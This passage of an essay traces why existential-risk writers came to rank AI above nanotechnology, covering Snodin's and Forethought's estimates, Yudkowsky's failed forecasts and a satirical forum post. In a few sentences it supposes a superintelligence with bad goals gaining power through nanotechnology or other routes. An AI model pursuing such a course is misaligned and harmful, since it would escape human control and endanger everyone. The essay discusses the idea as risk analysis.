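In 2022 Ben Snodin, a researcher who had considered whether nanotechnology deserved more attention, made a "wild guess" that advanced nanotechnology had a 1 to 2 percent chance of arriving within a couple of decades if AI did not transform the world first. He still wanted two or three people to spend at least half their time on the problem. That is a small number for a technology Bostrom had ranked as the top risk twenty years earlier, but it makes sense if the chance is small, the stakes are high and almost nobody else is working on it.

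In March 2025 the research group Forethought published *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which lists nanotechnology with biological weapons and drone swarms among the destructive technologies that advanced AI might bring. It estimates that if current trends continue until AIs contribute as much to research as people do, their contribution will then grow at least 25-fold a year, compared with about 4 percent a year for human research effort. This could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

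To show what this would mean for governments, the paper presents a scenario in which the events of 1925 to 2025 happen ten times as fast. The first atomic bomb falls three months after the Manhattan Project begins, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Gubrud had the same worry in 1997, writing that AI would leave governments too little time to cope with assemblers. But the paper also predicts that progress will be slower wherever it depends on expensive or lengthy experiments, which the first assembler may require.

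The paper also differs from the early case for AI first, in which Yudkowsky and Bostrom hoped that a friendly superintelligence would deal with nanotechnology. Forethought argues that some dangers may arrive before any AI that people can trust, and that some agreements will be possible only if governments make them in advance. On this view, solving the problem of AI's goals would still leave governments to deal with nanowar.

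### Why the order changed

The simplest explanation for the change is that assemblers failed to appear. This accounts for the low estimates of the 2010s and 2020s, but not for the first change of mind. Yudkowsky turned against rushing AI in 2002, when his published dates for nanotechnology were still in the future.

The split between Drexler's programme and funded nanoscience also helped AI to rank above nanotechnology as a risk. Umbrello and Baum note that the idea of assemblers helped to establish nanotechnology as a field, and that its scientists later played the idea down in favour of things they could make sooner. Some ethicists then argued that studying assemblers distracted people from existing nanotechnology. The engineer J. Storrs Hall blames materials scientists for discrediting Drexler's ideas to win government money. Competition for grants probably did some damage, but Smalley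 and Moriarty also had real scientific objections. Drexler's programme lost money, prestige and new recruits, and the danger receded partly because so few people were trying to build assemblers.

Neural networks, by contrast, improved quickly from about 2012 at tasks that anyone could check, and researchers could study how real systems misbehaved, which nobody could do with an assembler. This explains why concern about AI spread to funders, companies and governments. Yudkowsky and Bostrom, however, had reached their views about AI ten years earlier and had influential followers by the time progress sped up, so many newcomers learned to rank AI first from people who had not based that ranking on the recent progress.

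The best argument for ranking AI higher is that it is a more general danger. A superintelligence with bad goals could use nanotechnology, biology or some method that nobody has thought of. It could be dangerous even if everyone involved meant well, whereas someone would have to build a nanotechnic weapon deliberately.

This argument reclassifies some of the risk without reducing it. Suppose that assemblers have a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that an AI will have designed them in four out of five such cases. Someone who classifies disasters by weapon will put all 5 percent under nanotechnology, while someone who classifies them by original cause will put 4 percent under AI and 1 percent under nanotechnology. This reclassification probably explains part of the fall in nanotechnology's ranking.

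The link between AI and nanotechnology has also been awkward for people who warn about AI. The forum post *For FAI* objects to using molecular nanotechnology as the standard example of what a superintelligence could do. Its writer complained that seeing "all the physics swept under the rug" set off "every crackpot alarm I have". This is a reasonable concern about persuasion, because a reader who doubts assemblers may then doubt everything else. It is a weaker objection to the argument itself, which needs a superintelligence to have some route to power, but not necessarily nanotechnology.

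### What the failed forecasts show

A satirical post on a forum for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with limited money, recently revived the case for rushing friendly AI to prevent gray goo. It cites the Singularity Institute's expectation in 2000 that its AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. It then argues that if the future could hold 10<sup>52</sup> lives, and rushing AI has even a 10<sup>-40</sup> chance of saving them, the effort is worth a trillion lives. At $3,000 a life, it concludes, donors should be willing to spend $3 quadrillion.

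The writer then jokingly claims at least a 1 in 10<sup>48</sup> chance of personally building friendly AI in ten or twenty years on $1 million a year. That chance is worth 10,000 lives, or $30 million, which is more than the project's maximum cost of $20 million.

The satire is a good criticism of anyone who multiplies an invented, tiny probability by an enormous number of lives, since that calculation would justify almost any project. But Yudkowsky did not argue this way in 1999. He mistakenly believed that humanity had at most a 30 percent chance of surviving, and odds that low would be a reason to act even without counting 10<sup>52</sup> future people.

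The second target is Yudkowsky's record as a forecaster. In the comments on the post, one reader suggested that people who worry about AI remember their community's successful predictions and forget the failures. The satirist, writing seriously this time, compared these people to amateur investors who never check whether they have beaten the market. In 2008 a reader had already asked Yudkowsky how much his "gross past failures" had reduced his confidence in his current thinking.

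A failed forecast about nanotechnology is evidence about the forecaster, although the usual reply is logically correct that it cannot refute a different argument about AI. Suppose a reader thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be right 80 percent of the time or 20 percent of the time. The reader should give the first forecast a 50 percent chance of being right. If it fails, the chance for the next forecast falls to 32 percent.

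The drop matters a great deal to people who believe AI is dangerous because Yudkowsky believes it, but much less to those who have examined the argument themselves or studied how AI systems behave, since their evidence does not depend on his judgement. It should also matter less for his claims about AI's goals than for his dates, because the failed forecasts were mostly about timing.

In his arguments about both nanotechnology and AI, Yudkowsky moved from what the technology could do in principle to how soon it would do it, and he expected whoever had it first to become overwhelmingly powerful. With assemblers, the claim about what is possible has held up much better than the claim about speed, so critics have good reason to look hardest at the claim that a superintelligence could go from ideas to working machines in days.

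The failed forecasts most weaken the argument for rushing. In 1999 Yudkowsky wanted to accept any AI he could get because he expected nanowar before 2015, and no such war came. In 2008 he saw the same haste in researchers who told him that if they stopped to work on safety, someone less careful would build AI first. He admitted he used to say such things. He thought these researchers could vividly imagine losing the race, but not making a mistake that killed everyone.
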